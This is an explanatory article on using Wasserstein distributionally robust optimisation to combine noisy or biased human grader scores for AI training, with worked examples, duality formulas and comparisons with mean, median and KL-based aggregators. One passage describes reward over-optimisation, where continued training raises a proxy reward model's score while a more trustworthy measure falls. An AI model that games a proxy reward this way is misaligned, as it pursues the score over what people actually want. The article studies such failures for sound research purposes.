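# Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation as a way to combine noisy or biased human feedback

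## Combining graders' scores, and the idea of distributional robustness

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation is a method for making decisions from a limited and possibly unreliable sample of data. The decision-maker considers every distribution of data within a chosen distance of the sample and picks the option with the best worst-case result across them. The method comes from operations research and applied probability, where its early uses included investment portfolios and insurance. More recently, machine-learning researchers have applied it to human feedback, meaning the scores and comparisons that people give to AI outputs.

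A grader is any person or model that scores or compares AI outputs. Developers use this feedback both to train a system and to measure how good it is. Because any one grader may be tired, careless or lacking in expertise, developers often ask several to score the same output, but training and reporting results require a single number. An aggregator is a rule that turns the several scores into that number. Panels tend to be small because graders cost money. Rating scales vary, and Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, report scales with between 3 and 19 points in well-known AI training projects.

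### Noise, shared bias, and the two standard aggregators

Suppose an answer deserves 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and four graders give it 4, 5, 7 and 8. Their average is 6 because their errors cancel. Grader error that averages out over many independent graders is called noise. The errors here have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Averaging four such graders reduces this to about 0.8, and averaging a hundred reduces it to about 0.16.

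Now suppose that all four graders also like the answer's confident tone and add 2 points for it. The scores become 6, 7, 9 and 10, and the average is 8. With a hundred more graders who share this taste, the average would still be about 8, with less random variation. Error in the same direction across graders is called shared bias, and adding more graders does not remove it.

Noise still causes problems when someone picks the answer with the highest score. If fifty answers all deserve a 6, and a separate panel of four graders scores each one with normally distributed errors of the size above, the highest panel average will be about 7.8. Whoever picks that answer will be disappointed. Operations researchers call this the optimizer's curse, one of the problems distributional robustness is meant to ease.

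Some disagreement fits neither description. Graders may use scales differently, so one person's 7 is another's 5. *How should we aggregate ratings?* (Raban, 2024) shows that, under weak assumptions, the equal-weights average is then inconsistent, meaning it does not converge on the true value however much data is collected. Raban's remedy also uses Wasserstein distance, but it averages the raters' personal scales and involves no worst case. On some questions, there may be no true score. Kagrecha and colleagues asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes and tried to predict the spread of opinion in one half of the group from a few members of the other. With yes-or-no answers, plain averaging did about as well as a learned aggregator. For the same accuracy, the learned aggregator needed about 44% fewer people than averaging with five-point answers and 54% fewer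 with eleven-point answers. The choice of aggregator therefore matters more on the fine-grained scales that AI developers favour, at least when the target is a distribution of opinion and there are past panels to learn from.

The two standard aggregators, the mean and the median, need no learning. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number, and the median is the middle score in order of size, or the midpoint of the middle two. For the scores 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, both equal 6. If the 8 becomes 1,000, the mean jumps to 204.4 while the median stays at 6. Statisticians summarise this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted scores that can move an aggregator's output arbitrarily far. On an unbounded scale, the breakdown point is one half for the median but only 1/*n* for the mean of *n* scores, which is near 0 for a large panel.

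Real rating scales are bounded, so on a scale from 0 to 10 a single grader out of ten can shift the mean by at most 1 point. The median can still move when the share of changed scores is below its breakdown point. In the example, changing the 4 and the 5 to 10s raises it from 6 to 8. The median also gives no protection against the graders' shared preference for confident answers, since the median of 6, 7, 9 and 10 is 8, the same as the mean.

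### The distance between two sets of scores

To speak of distributions "close to" the observed scores, one needs a distance between distributions. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, offer the picture of reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand has to move and how far. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that scores must travel to turn one distribution into the other:

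$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|X-Y|$$

Here π is a transport plan, a joint distribution that pairs scores X from P with scores Y from Q, and the infimum is the smallest value that any such plan achieves.

The Wasserstein distance is easy to compute by hand when the scores are single numbers. Suppose ten graders give 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8, and we lower the three 8s to 6. Three scores move 2 points each, for a total of 6 points, or an average of 0.6 over the ten scores. This average is the distance if no other pairing of old and new scores gives a smaller one. For two equally long lists of numbers, pairing them in order of size always gives the smallest average. The new list in order is 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, so the gaps between paired scores are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. They add up to 6, so the distance is 0.6.

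Changing one grader's 8 to a 2 gives the same distance, 0.6, as lowering all ten scores by 0.6. In its basic form, the distance therefore treats a large error by one grader the same as a small bias shared by all of them. Some versions raise the distance each score moves to a power *p* before averaging, then take the *p*-th root, which gives large moves more weight. With *p* = 2, changing the one score gives a distance of about 1.9, while lowering all ten still gives 0.6.

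The main alternative to the Wasserstein distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares probabilities point by point and ignores how far apart the points are. In its usual form, it is infinite if the other distribution gives any weight to a score that no grader gave. If nobody on the panel gave a 4, no distribution in a KL neighbourhood of the panel's scores gives any weight to a 4, though a more careful grader may have given one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) similarly object in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that when the true distribution is continuous, a KL neighbourhood of a finite sample contains it with probability zero. The problem matters much less on a five-point scale with a large panel, because graders will probably have used every point.

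### The worst case within a radius

The ambiguity set is the set of distributions that the method guards against, here all those within a given Wasserstein distance of the observed scores. The largest distance allowed is the radius, written ε. The decision problem is then

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[h(x,\xi)\big]$$

P̂ is the observed distribution, which gives each of the N scores a weight of 1/N. The decision is x, the uncertain score is ξ, and h(x, ξ) is the loss from choosing x when the score turns out to be ξ. The formula can be read as a game in which the decision-maker moves first. An opponent then shifts the scores, by at most ε on average, to hurt that decision as much as possible. Knowing this, the decision-maker picks the x that makes the worst-case expected loss as small as possible.

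The formula can be applied to a panel of graders in two natural ways. The first gives a conservative score, which is the lowest average score an output has under any distribution in the ambiguity set. The second gives a consensus estimate, which is the single value with the smallest worst-case expected error over the set. Both have simple closed-form solutions in common cases.

The larger ε is, the more pessimistic the answer becomes. When ε is zero, the opponent cannot change the distribution of observed scores, so the problem reduces to ordinary averaging of losses over those scores. The method is often criticised as too pessimistic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, observe that the plain method often shrinks a statistical model's estimates too far towards zero, and they use outside knowledge to narrow the ambiguity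 set and prevent this.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a principled way to choose the radius. If the N observations are independent draws from the true distribution, and that distribution doesn't have heavy tails (on a bounded rating scale it can't), a formula gives a radius large enough for the Wasserstein ball to contain the true distribution at any chosen confidence level. The worst-case loss over the ball is then, with the same confidence, an upper bound on the expected loss on new data. For one-dimensional quantities such as scores, the radius eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many graders. They warn that the formula gives a larger radius than necessary, and recommend tuning the radius by cross-validation or resampling. Five scores for an output leave little to resample, so one would presumably have to tune a common radius over many outputs.

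The guarantee assumes that the data are independent draws from the true distribution. Noisy scores from graders who do not influence one another come reasonably close to meeting this assumption, if the true distribution means the one that a very large panel would produce. A shared bias violates it. If every grader adds 2 points, the scores are draws from a distribution at a Wasserstein distance of exactly 2 from the right one. A radius that shrinks as graders join the panel will eventually fall below 2, and the ambiguity set will then keep tightening around the wrong distribution. The guarantee covers sampling error, so protection against shared bias requires a radius based on a belief about how large that bias might be.

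### From stock control to human feedback

The worst-case approach goes back to Scarf's 1958 work on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how much to stock before knowing the demand. Pflug and Wozabal were using Wasserstein ambiguity sets by 2007, but the resulting problems were hard to solve because the opponent chooses among infinitely many distributions. The best available algorithms were slow and could miss the true optimum. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn removed much of this difficulty by showing that for many useful loss functions the problem is equivalent to a finite convex programme, often a linear one, which standard software can solve.

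Blanchet and Murthy (2016) reached similar mathematics in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, starting from a different question, how wrong a calculated risk could be if the model behind it was wrong. For example, an insurer's calculated probability of ruin could be wrong because the analyst replaced the real flow of claims with a more convenient random process. They proved that the worst case over all distributions within a given transport cost equals the solution of a much smaller problem, essentially a search over a single number. Gao and Kleywegt independently published a very similar result within days.

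Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, then used Wasserstein ambiguity sets to guard against environments that differ somewhat from the training environment, such as a second robot arm with slightly different dynamics. According to Zhu and colleagues, work on human feedback kept this approach but treated the preferences of the people who supply the data as uncertain, instead of the behaviour of the environment.

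Those preferences usually come as pairwise comparisons, in which a grader sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The usual statistical model, Bradley-Terry, assigns each response a hidden reward, and the probability that a grader prefers one response depends on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A response with a reward higher by 1 is preferred about 73% of the time.

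In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on human comparisons of responses to predict how highly people would rate an output. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It uses an algebraic identity to show that a language model's probabilities, compared with those of a reference model, imply a reward for every response. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

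### Three places for the ambiguity set

A designer can put the ambiguity set around one output's scores, the preference data, or the reward that a model is trained to earn. These methods address different concerns, and evidence for one does not necessarily apply to another.

The most literal way to combine graders is to put a Wasserstein ball around the scores that a panel gives a single output, as all the numerical examples above do. The closest published work is *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization* by Guo, Yi and Wang (2024), who study items that several crowdworkers have sorted into classes. They compute a probability distribution over each item's true class from the workers' labels and an estimate of how often each worker confuses one class with another. Since that distribution may be wrong, they put a Wasserstein ball around it and train a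 classifier against the worst case inside. Their distribution already accounts for the workers' reliability, whereas a ball around raw scores takes no account of who gave them. The paper's main error bound also treats any two different classes as equally far apart, so it doesn't use the feature that makes Wasserstein distance attractive for numerical scores, which is that a 7 is nearer to an 8 than to a 2.

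More of the work on language models puts the ambiguity set around the preference data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) treats each record (a prompt, two responses and a verdict) as one draw from a distribution, and trains with DPO against the worst distribution within the radius. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) does the same for a training method that fits the difference in reward between two responses. Xu and colleagues are mainly concerned with preference shift, since the people who use the finished model may want different things from the people who supplied the data. This is a different problem from careless or biased grading, although the same mathematics can express both. Their method also uses a single pooled dataset without group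 labels, so it cannot distinguish an unreliable grader's odd verdict from one that reflects a minority's consistent tastes.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) put the ambiguity set around the learned reward to address over-optimisation. A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and in an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023), continued training kept raising the proxy's score while a more trustworthy reward first rose and then fell. For each prompt, the ambiguity set therefore contains alternative rewards for the possible responses, within a fixed distance of the reward model's own. Standard robust optimisation uses the lowest reward a policy might earn as the worst case. Wang, Liu and Blanchet instead use the largest regret, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy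 for the same alternative rewards, which they argue leads to less needless caution. However, their method starts from the reward model rather than individual graders' scores. If most graders over-reward confident answers, the reward model learns to do so too, and the ambiguity set is centred on its inflated scores.

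## What the method computes from a set of scores

As an example, one panel of five graders gives output A scores of 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, so its mean and median are both 7. Another panel of five gives output B scores of 3, 7, 9, 9 and 9, for a mean of 7.4 and a median of 9. B ranks higher on both measures, although one grader gave it a low score. In the simplest settings, putting a Wasserstein ball around each panel's scores doesn't change that order.

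Nobody can search every distribution in the ball directly, so the derivations below rely on a shortcut called strong duality. In the form that Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) give in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the worst case of a loss ℓ is

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\xi)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\varepsilon^p+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_{z}\big[\ell(z)-\gamma|z-\xi_i|^p\big]\Big\}$$

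Here sup means the largest value the opponent can reach or approach, and p is the order of the distance (1 for the basic version, 2 for the version that squares each move). The right side replaces the opponent's fixed budget ε on the left with a penalty γ on movement. The opponent can then treat each grader's score ξᵢ separately, moving it to whichever value z gives the largest loss after subtracting the penalty. The only number left to search over is γ.

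### The conservative score

To find the lowest mean in the ball, start by lowering every score by ε. This uses up the budget and lowers the mean by ε. The opponent can't do better, because a score has to travel a full point to take a point off the total. On a scale with no ends, therefore,

$$\text{conservative score}=\text{mean}-\varepsilon$$

Duality gives the same answer. Take the loss to be −ξ, so that low scores are bad, and p = 1, and let γ be the penalty per point of movement. If γ is below 1, each point of downward movement adds more to the loss than the penalty subtracts, so the opponent pushes the scores down without limit. If γ is 1 or more, the opponent gains nothing by moving the scores. The best γ is therefore , and the worst-case loss is ε minus the mean. This is a special case of a bound in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016),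 which says that the average of any function changes within the ball by at most its steepest slope times the radius. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove a matching result for language-model rewards, that the averages an opponent can produce are exactly those within the radius of the original average, whatever the order of the distance.

With a radius of 0.5, A's score falls to 6.5 and B's to 6.9. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order, so the output with the highest conservative score is also the one with the highest mean. (With a single ball around a model's rewards for all its possible responses, the reduction instead depends on how the model distributes probability over them.) The radius does matter when a developer compares the score with a fixed threshold. For example, releasing only outputs with a conservative score of at least 6 means requiring a mean of at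 least 6 + ε.

The conservative score is exactly as sensitive to one outlying grader as the mean is, so the word "robust" can mislead here. If one of B's graders changes a 9 to a 0, both the conservative score and the mean fall by 1.8 points.

### The consensus estimate

The form of the consensus estimate c depends on how one measures error. Start with absolute error and the basic distance. Moving a score by one point changes its distance from c by at most one point, so the opponent can add at most ε to the average error. Moving every score away from c by ε achieves this:

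$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q|\xi-c|=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N|\xi_i-c|+\varepsilon$$

The added ε is the same for every c, so the best c is the one that minimises the ordinary average absolute error, which is the median. If more scores lie above c than below it, raising c slightly moves it closer to more scores than it moves away from, so the average error falls until the two sides balance. For B, the best c is 9 at every radius. Its average error is 1.6, so the worst case at a radius of 0.5 is 2.1.

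Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove the general rule that, on an unbounded scale, the worst case of a convex loss is the average loss plus κε, where κ is the steepest slope of the loss. They also remark that if κ is the same for every decision, the robust problem has the same solutions as minimising the average loss, at every radius ε.

Their example is the newsvendor's loss, which penalises stocking too much and stocking too little at different rates. Suppose, similarly, that overrating an answer by a point does three times as much harm as underrating it by a point. The steepest slope is then 3, the worst case is the average loss plus 3ε, and the best estimate is the 25th percentile of the scores, which for B is 7 instead of 9. This estimate is more cautious than the median only because overrating does more harm than underrating, and the radius ε still has no effect on it.

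Squared error needs the 2-Wasserstein distance. With the basic distance and no ends to the scale, the opponent can take a weight of ε/ρ and move it a distance ρ. The move costs ε and adds roughly ερ to the squared error, which grows without limit as ρ does. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use this construction to show that the worst case is infinite at any positive radius. With the 2-Wasserstein distance, long moves cost the square of their length as well, and the worst case is finite:

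$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q(\xi-c)^2=\big(R(c)+\varepsilon\big)^2,\qquad R(c)=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\xi_i-c)^2}$$

This follows from the duality formula. For a score at distance d from c and a penalty γ above 1, the opponent does best by moving the score to distance dγ/(γ − 1), which leaves a net loss of d²γ/(γ − 1). Averaging this loss over the panel and adding γε² gives γε² + R²γ/(γ − 1), which is smallest at γ = 1 + R/ε, where it equals (R + ε)². At this γ, the opponent multiplies every score's distance from c by 1 + ε/R.

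R(c)² equals the variance of the scores plus the squared gap between c and their mean, so the mean minimises it. For B, the answer is 7.4 at every radius, and the worst-case squared error is about 8.0 at a radius of 0.5. The worst case can't exceed (R + ε)² by Minkowski's inequality, which *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) also uses to bound the worst case for more general losses.

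The choice between mean and median therefore depends on the choice of loss, and the ball doesn't help someone decide between them. The method does change the solution in other problems. In the linear regressions of Wang, Wang and colleagues, the worst case has the same shape, a root mean squared error plus a penalty, all squared. But the opponent there perturbs the inputs, which the model multiplies by its coefficients, so larger coefficients give the opponent more leverage and the method shrinks them. In the portfolios that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn study, the weight on each asset determines how much harm a bad return can do, and the best portfolio moves towards equal weights as the radius grows. A single estimate c doesn't multiply the scores, so the opponent has the same leverage whichever c the decision-maker picks.

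### Scales with ends

Real rating scales have ends, and these change the answers, mostly at large radii. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of a limit with a general example, in which there is a single observation of 0 and the loss is the amount by which a value exceeds 1. With no upper limit, the worst-case expected loss is the radius ε, which the opponent approaches by moving a tiny weight very far. If values cannot exceed 2 and the radius is below 2, the opponent has to move more weight a shorter distance, and the worst case falls to ε/2.

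On a scale from 0 to 10, the conservative score cannot fall below 0, so with the basic distance it is the larger of 0 and mean − ε. Outputs with means below ε tie at 0, and the order of the rest stays the same. Restricting the opponent to whole-number scores does not change this score, since the opponent can still move part of a grader's weight by one step.

With the 2-Wasserstein distance, a divided panel can rank above a unanimous panel with a higher mean if some of its scores are already at the bottom of the scale. Suppose half of one panel's graders give 0 and half give 10, for a mean of 5, while everyone on another panel gives 5.2. With a radius of 1, the unanimous panel's conservative score is 4.2. On the divided panel, the opponent can lower only the tens. Because the distance squares the size of each change, the most the opponent can do is lower each ten by 1.41 points, which reduces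 the panel's mean by 0.71 to 4.29.

For the consensus estimate, the opponent can do less once scores reach the ends of the scale. Under absolute error, let D be the average absolute distance of the scores from their median. A radius of 5 − D is just large enough for the opponent to move the lower half of the scores to 0 and the upper half to 10, which gives every estimate between 0 and 10 an average error of 5. At larger radii the midpoint is the best choice, because it is the only estimate whose average error never exceeds 5 under any distribution. At smaller radii the median is the best choice, because it stays in the middle even when the opponent pushes the lower half down and the upper half up. The estimate therefore jumps from the median to the midpoint when the radius passes 5 − D. For B, where D is 1.6, it is 9 at any radius below 3.4 and 5 at any radius above.

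With squared error, the estimate changes gradually instead. The mean stays optimal until the opponent stretches the scores so far that one reaches an end of the scale, which for B happens at a radius of about 1.5. The estimate then falls from 7.4, reaching 5 at a radius of about 4.5. Both radii are large for a ten-point scale. The midpoint is a reasonable answer for a decision-maker who believes the scores might be almost anything, but at that stage the estimate no longer uses the panel's scores.

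### Yes-or-no preferences

In a pairwise comparison, a verdict of 1 means the grader prefers the first response, and 0 means the second. Flipping a verdict changes it by 1, so with the basic distance, a radius of ε lets the opponent flip up to a share ε of the verdicts.

Suppose seven out of ten graders prefer the first response. Its worst-case share of the votes is 0.7 − ε, and the second response's is 0.3 − ε, or zero if ε is above 0.3. The first response has the larger worst-case share until ε reaches 0.7, when both shares are zero and the method can't rank one above the other. Equal radii therefore preserve the majority vote, just as they preserve the ranking by mean.

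This holds even when the opponent could overturn the majority. At a radius of 0.3, the first response's true support could be as low as 40%, but the second's could be as low as zero, so the first is still the safer choice. The calculation becomes useful if the developer has a third option, such as discarding the comparison or paying for more graders. A natural rule is to keep a comparison only if the majority would survive the worst case, which here means that 0.7 − ε is above 0.5.

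### Radii that differ between outputs

Unequal radii can reverse a ranking. A overtakes B if B's radius exceeds A's by more than 0.4 points, the difference between their means. A developer might want unequal radii because one output had fewer graders, or because it concerned a technical subject on which graders make more mistakes. Unequal radii don't affect the consensus estimate on an unbounded scale, since each output's estimate is the same at every radius.

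The radius can be tied to the panel's spread, for example by setting it to half the standard deviation of the panel's scores. With five graders, this equals one standard error, the usual estimate of how much the mean would vary from panel to panel. A's radius is then 0.32 and B's is 1.17, which gives conservative scores of 6.7 and 6.2, so A now ranks above B. The rule has become "mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation", which penalises disagreement. This penalty comes from the choice of radius. With a fixed radius, five scores of 7 would get the same conservative score as a panel that ranges from 3 to 10 with a mean of 7.

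Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give some support for a radius that depends on the data. They note that their own formula for the radius ignores the observed values, and that letting the radius vary with those values would use the data more efficiently. But a radius based on the spread of the scores penalises differences of taste as well as carelessness. It is also smallest when a panel agrees, even if the panel agrees because everyone makes the same mistake.

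### The Kullback–Leibler alternative

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball penalises disagreement without any special choice of radius, because its opponent can change only the weights on the existing scores, not the scores themselves. If all the scores are equal, reweighting them has no effect.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) work this out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* for several reward models that score the same response. The algebra is the same for several people. Instead of a fixed radius, they charge the opponent β for each unit of KL divergence from the original weights. The opponent then weights each score rᵢ in proportion to e^(−rᵢ/β), so low scores count for more, and the resulting score is the log-mean-exponential

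$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\ln\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)\;\approx\;\text{mean}-\frac{\text{variance}}{2\beta}$$

A large β penalises reweighting heavily and gives a combined score close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the combined score approaches the lowest score on the panel. The approximation, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution and good when β is large compared with their spread. Other researchers had used the same rule, with a tunable multiple, for groups of reward models.

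A fixed KL radius ρ gives a slightly different penalty. For small ρ, choosing the β that makes the KL constraint bind turns the approximation into the mean minus √(2ρ) standard deviations. The spread-based Wasserstein radius above gives a penalty of the same form, but here the form follows from the geometry of the KL ball.

| Rule | A: 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | B: 3, 7, 9, 9, 9 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
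| Mean | 7.00 | 7.40 | B |
| Median | 7 | 9 | B |
| Conservative score, radius 0.5 for both | 6.50 | 6.90 | B |
| Conservative score, radius half the standard deviation | 6.68 | 6.23 | A |
| KL penalty, β = 10 | 6.98 | 7.10 | B |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 6.90 | 5.72 | A |

At β = 2, the opponent gives 78% of B's weight to the single grader who scored it 3. A developer would want this if that grader noticed a real error that the others missed, but if the grader misread the question, B's result depends mostly on the least reliable person on the panel. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the exact formula is sensitive to outliers at small β.

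The mean-minus-variance approximation can fail in a different way, by producing a score lower than any the graders gave, as it does for B at β = 0.5, where the score is 1.96. Hahami and colleagues show the same effect with ten reward models, eight of which rate a suspect response highly while two flag it, and point out that no reweighting of the ten scores could produce a value that low. They still recommend the approximation as the default for small groups, because higher-order features of the distribution are even harder to estimate than the variance. With five scores, they put the relative error of the variance estimate at about 71%.

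Their paper also proposes 1/(2β) as a principled multiple for the variance, with β taken from the penalty that already keeps a trained model close to its starting point. The choice is less principled than that suggests, because the two penalties do different jobs and the paper says it ties them together for simplicity. Uncertainty also doesn't have to lower the score. The same paper uses Bayesian inference, with no opponent, to derive an "optimistic" formula in which disagreement raises the score. For B at β = 2, this formula gives 8.24. Whether disagreement should count against an output is therefore a decision about which mistakes are worse.

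### What the method assumes

The method assumes that the ball contains the true distribution, meaning the distribution of scores that a very large panel of careful, unbiased graders would give. If it does, the true mean is at least as high as the conservative score.

The method also needs the distances between scores to be meaningful. The basic Wasserstein distance treats a move from 3 to 4 as equal to a move from 8 to 9, which is hard to defend on a scale where 3 means "harmful" and 4 means "unhelpful". The numbers on such a scale are partly arbitrary, yet they can change the result. If "harmful" counted as 0 instead of 3, B's mean would drop to 6.8 and A would rank higher at any equal radius. B's median would still be 9, because the median depends only on the order of the scores when the number of graders is odd.

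The method requires graders to use a common scale, because a low raw score can come from a poor answer or a harsh grader, and putting a ball around the scores doesn't separate the two. If different people grade different outputs, a developer has to correct for harshness before applying the method. Raban's result on the inconsistency of equal-weights averages also applies to the conservative score, because subtracting a constant from an inconsistent estimate doesn't make it consistent.

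Finally, whoever uses the method has to know a suitable radius. The radius doesn't affect some results, such as rankings at equal radii, but it matters for release thresholds, comparisons between panels of different sizes, and any claim that a score is a safe lower bound.

### Choosing a radius for noise

If graders err independently, the formula of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn can supply a radius. It comes from a known bound on how far a sample is likely to be from its source. For one-dimensional data such as scores, and radii up to 1, the bound takes the form

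$$\Pr\{W(P,\hat P)\ge\varepsilon\}\le c_1e^{-c_2N\varepsilon^2}$$

where P is the distribution that the graders' scores come from, and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on how heavy its tails are. Setting the right-hand side to a tolerable failure probability α and solving for the radius gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(c_1/\alpha)}{c_2N}}$$

The number of graders, N, appears under the square root, which gives the 1/√N rate. The failure probability, α, appears inside a logarithm, so the numerator grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Cutting α from 5% to 1% adds only ln 5, or about 1.6, to the numerator.

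Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give three reasons why this radius is too large in practice. The known values of the constants are loose, the formula does not use the observed data, and the worst-case loss can be a valid bound even when the true distribution is outside the ball. The last reason matters a great deal for conservative scores because they only need the panel's mean to be within ε of the true mean, which is a much weaker condition than the whole distribution being within ε.

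Ordinary statistics is enough to meet the weaker demand. If individual errors are normal with a known standard deviation of 1.6 points, a radius of 1.645 × 1.6/√N puts the conservative score below the true mean 95% of the time. The radius is 1.18 with five graders, 0.59 with twenty and 0.29 with eighty. The conservative score is the standard one-sided 95% confidence limit for the mean. Using it can change a ranking when panels differ in size. An output that averages 7.4 over five graders gets a conservative score of 6.2, which is lower than the 6.4 for an output that averages 7.0 over twenty.

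Picking the best of many outputs needs a larger radius. In the earlier example, fifty answers all deserve a 6, each is graded by a panel of four, and the highest average is about 7.8. The 95% radius for a panel of four is 1.3, so the winner's conservative score is about 6.5, still above the 6 it deserves. That radius is right for one answer chosen in advance, but this answer won because its errors were unusually favourable. To cover all fifty answers at once with 95% confidence, a simple correction allows each a failure probability of 0.1%. The radius rises to about 2.5 and the winner's score falls to 5.3. Kuhn and colleagues say that robust decisions "under-promise and over-deliver", but with equal radii the same answer wins either way, so the only benefit for a panel of graders is the more cautious score.

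Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prefer tuning the radius on data to using the formula. Tuning works well when the radius changes the decision. In their simulated market of ten assets, with samples of 30, 300 and 3,000 observations, portfolios did better on new data as the radius grew to a critical value, and worse beyond it. Five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn, gave slightly better portfolios than a single split but took five times as much computation. Tuning would have no effect on a consensus estimate on an unbounded scale, because every radius gives the same estimate and so the same error on the held-out scores.

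A conservative score does have a radius to tune. A developer could split many panels in half and look for the smallest radius, the same for all panels, at which the conservative score from one half is usually below the mean of the other. This would somewhat overstate the noise, because the second half is noisy too, and it would miss any error that both halves share.

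## What happens when most graders share a bias

A simple formula gives the distance by which a shared bias moves a panel's scores. Suppose a fraction α of the graders add *b* points to the score they would honestly give, and the rest report honestly. One way to turn the honest scores into the observed ones is to move the biased graders' scores up by *b* and leave the others alone, which moves the scores by αb on average. No other plan does it for less, because the observed mean is αb above the honest mean, and a mean can't rise by more than the average distance its scores travel. The 1-Wasserstein distance is therefore

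$$W(P_{\text{honest}},P_{\text{observed}})=\alpha b$$

If six graders in ten add 3 points, the distance is 1.8, and a ball around the observed scores contains the honest ones only if its radius is at least 1.8. (If some scores hit the top of the scale, αb becomes the average number of points actually added.)

With noise, the conservative score can be a valid lower bound even when the ball does not contain the true distribution, because only the mean has to be within ε. A bias in one direction removes this slack because it shifts the mean by the full αb. The conservative score then stays at or below the honest mean only if ε is at least αb.

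The shift in the mean score, αb, doesn't depend on the number of graders. Suppose two graders in five add 3 points, which raises the mean by 1.2, and individual scores also have noise with a standard deviation of 1.6. A developer who knows about the noise but not the bias uses the 95% radius from the previous section and expects the conservative score to be too high 5% of the time. It is too high about 51% of the time with five graders and 96% with twenty. With eighty, it is too high nearly 100% of the time, because the radius has shrunk to 0.29 while the bias is still 1.2.

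Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, find that a larger panel doesn't help in a harsher setting either, where some experts collude to mislead whoever combines their yes-or-no reports. They compare each rule for combining reports with an ideal one that sees only the honest reports and knows how those reports relate to the truth. If the dishonest share γ is small enough, the extra absolute error that dishonesty causes under the best rule is of order γ/(1 − 2γ), however many experts there are. This expression equals 0.125 when a tenth of the experts are dishonest and about 0.33 when a fifth are.

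Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most published guarantees for Wasserstein robustness need a radius that vanishes as the sample grows, so the method guards against overfitting rather than a lasting shift. For lasting shifts, they derive a bound on the excess loss of a decision fitted to one distribution and used on another. One term of the bound is the steepest slope of the loss times the distance from the new distribution to the nearest edge of the ball. For biased graders, that distance is αb − ε, or zero once ε exceeds αb. A second term grows with ε and represents the extra loss caused by being cautious.

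For a single panel's consensus estimate on an unbounded scale, the estimate is the same at every radius, and so is its actual error. The bound still makes a larger radius look helpful up to a point, because its first term improves.

### Ten graders and two answers

In this example, ten graders score two new outputs from 0 to 10. A deserves 4 and B deserves 6, and unbiased graders give exactly those scores. In each row of the table, some graders share a bias about one of the outputs, perhaps because they like its confident tone. Each entry gives the scores of A and B, in that order, and whether the rule correctly ranks B first.

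| Shared bias | Mean | Median | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four graders add 6 to A | 6.4, 6.0: wrong | 4, 6: right | 3.5, 6.0: right |
| Six add 3 to A | 5.8, 6.0: right | 7, 6: wrong | 4.3, 6.0: right |
| Eight add 3 to A | 6.4, 6.0: wrong | 7, 6: wrong | 5.2, 6.0: right |
| All ten add 3 to A | 7.0, 6.0: wrong | 7, 6: wrong | 7.0, 6.0: wrong |
| Six subtract 3 from B | 4.0, 4.2: right | 4, 3: wrong | 4.0, 2.7: wrong |

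The table has no column for the conservative score with equal radii because that score always ranks outputs in the same order as the mean. It therefore protects a ranking from biased graders no better than averaging does.

The mean puts A first when αb is more than 2 points, the true gap between the outputs. Four graders out of ten who add 6 points raise A's mean score by 2.4, which is enough to put A first, while six who add 3 raise it by only 1.8. The median depends mostly on how many graders share the bias and hardly at all on its size. It doesn't change when four graders add 6 points, but it rises by the full 3 when six graders add 3. So the median is better against a large bias in a minority, and the mean can be better against a moderate bias in a small majority.

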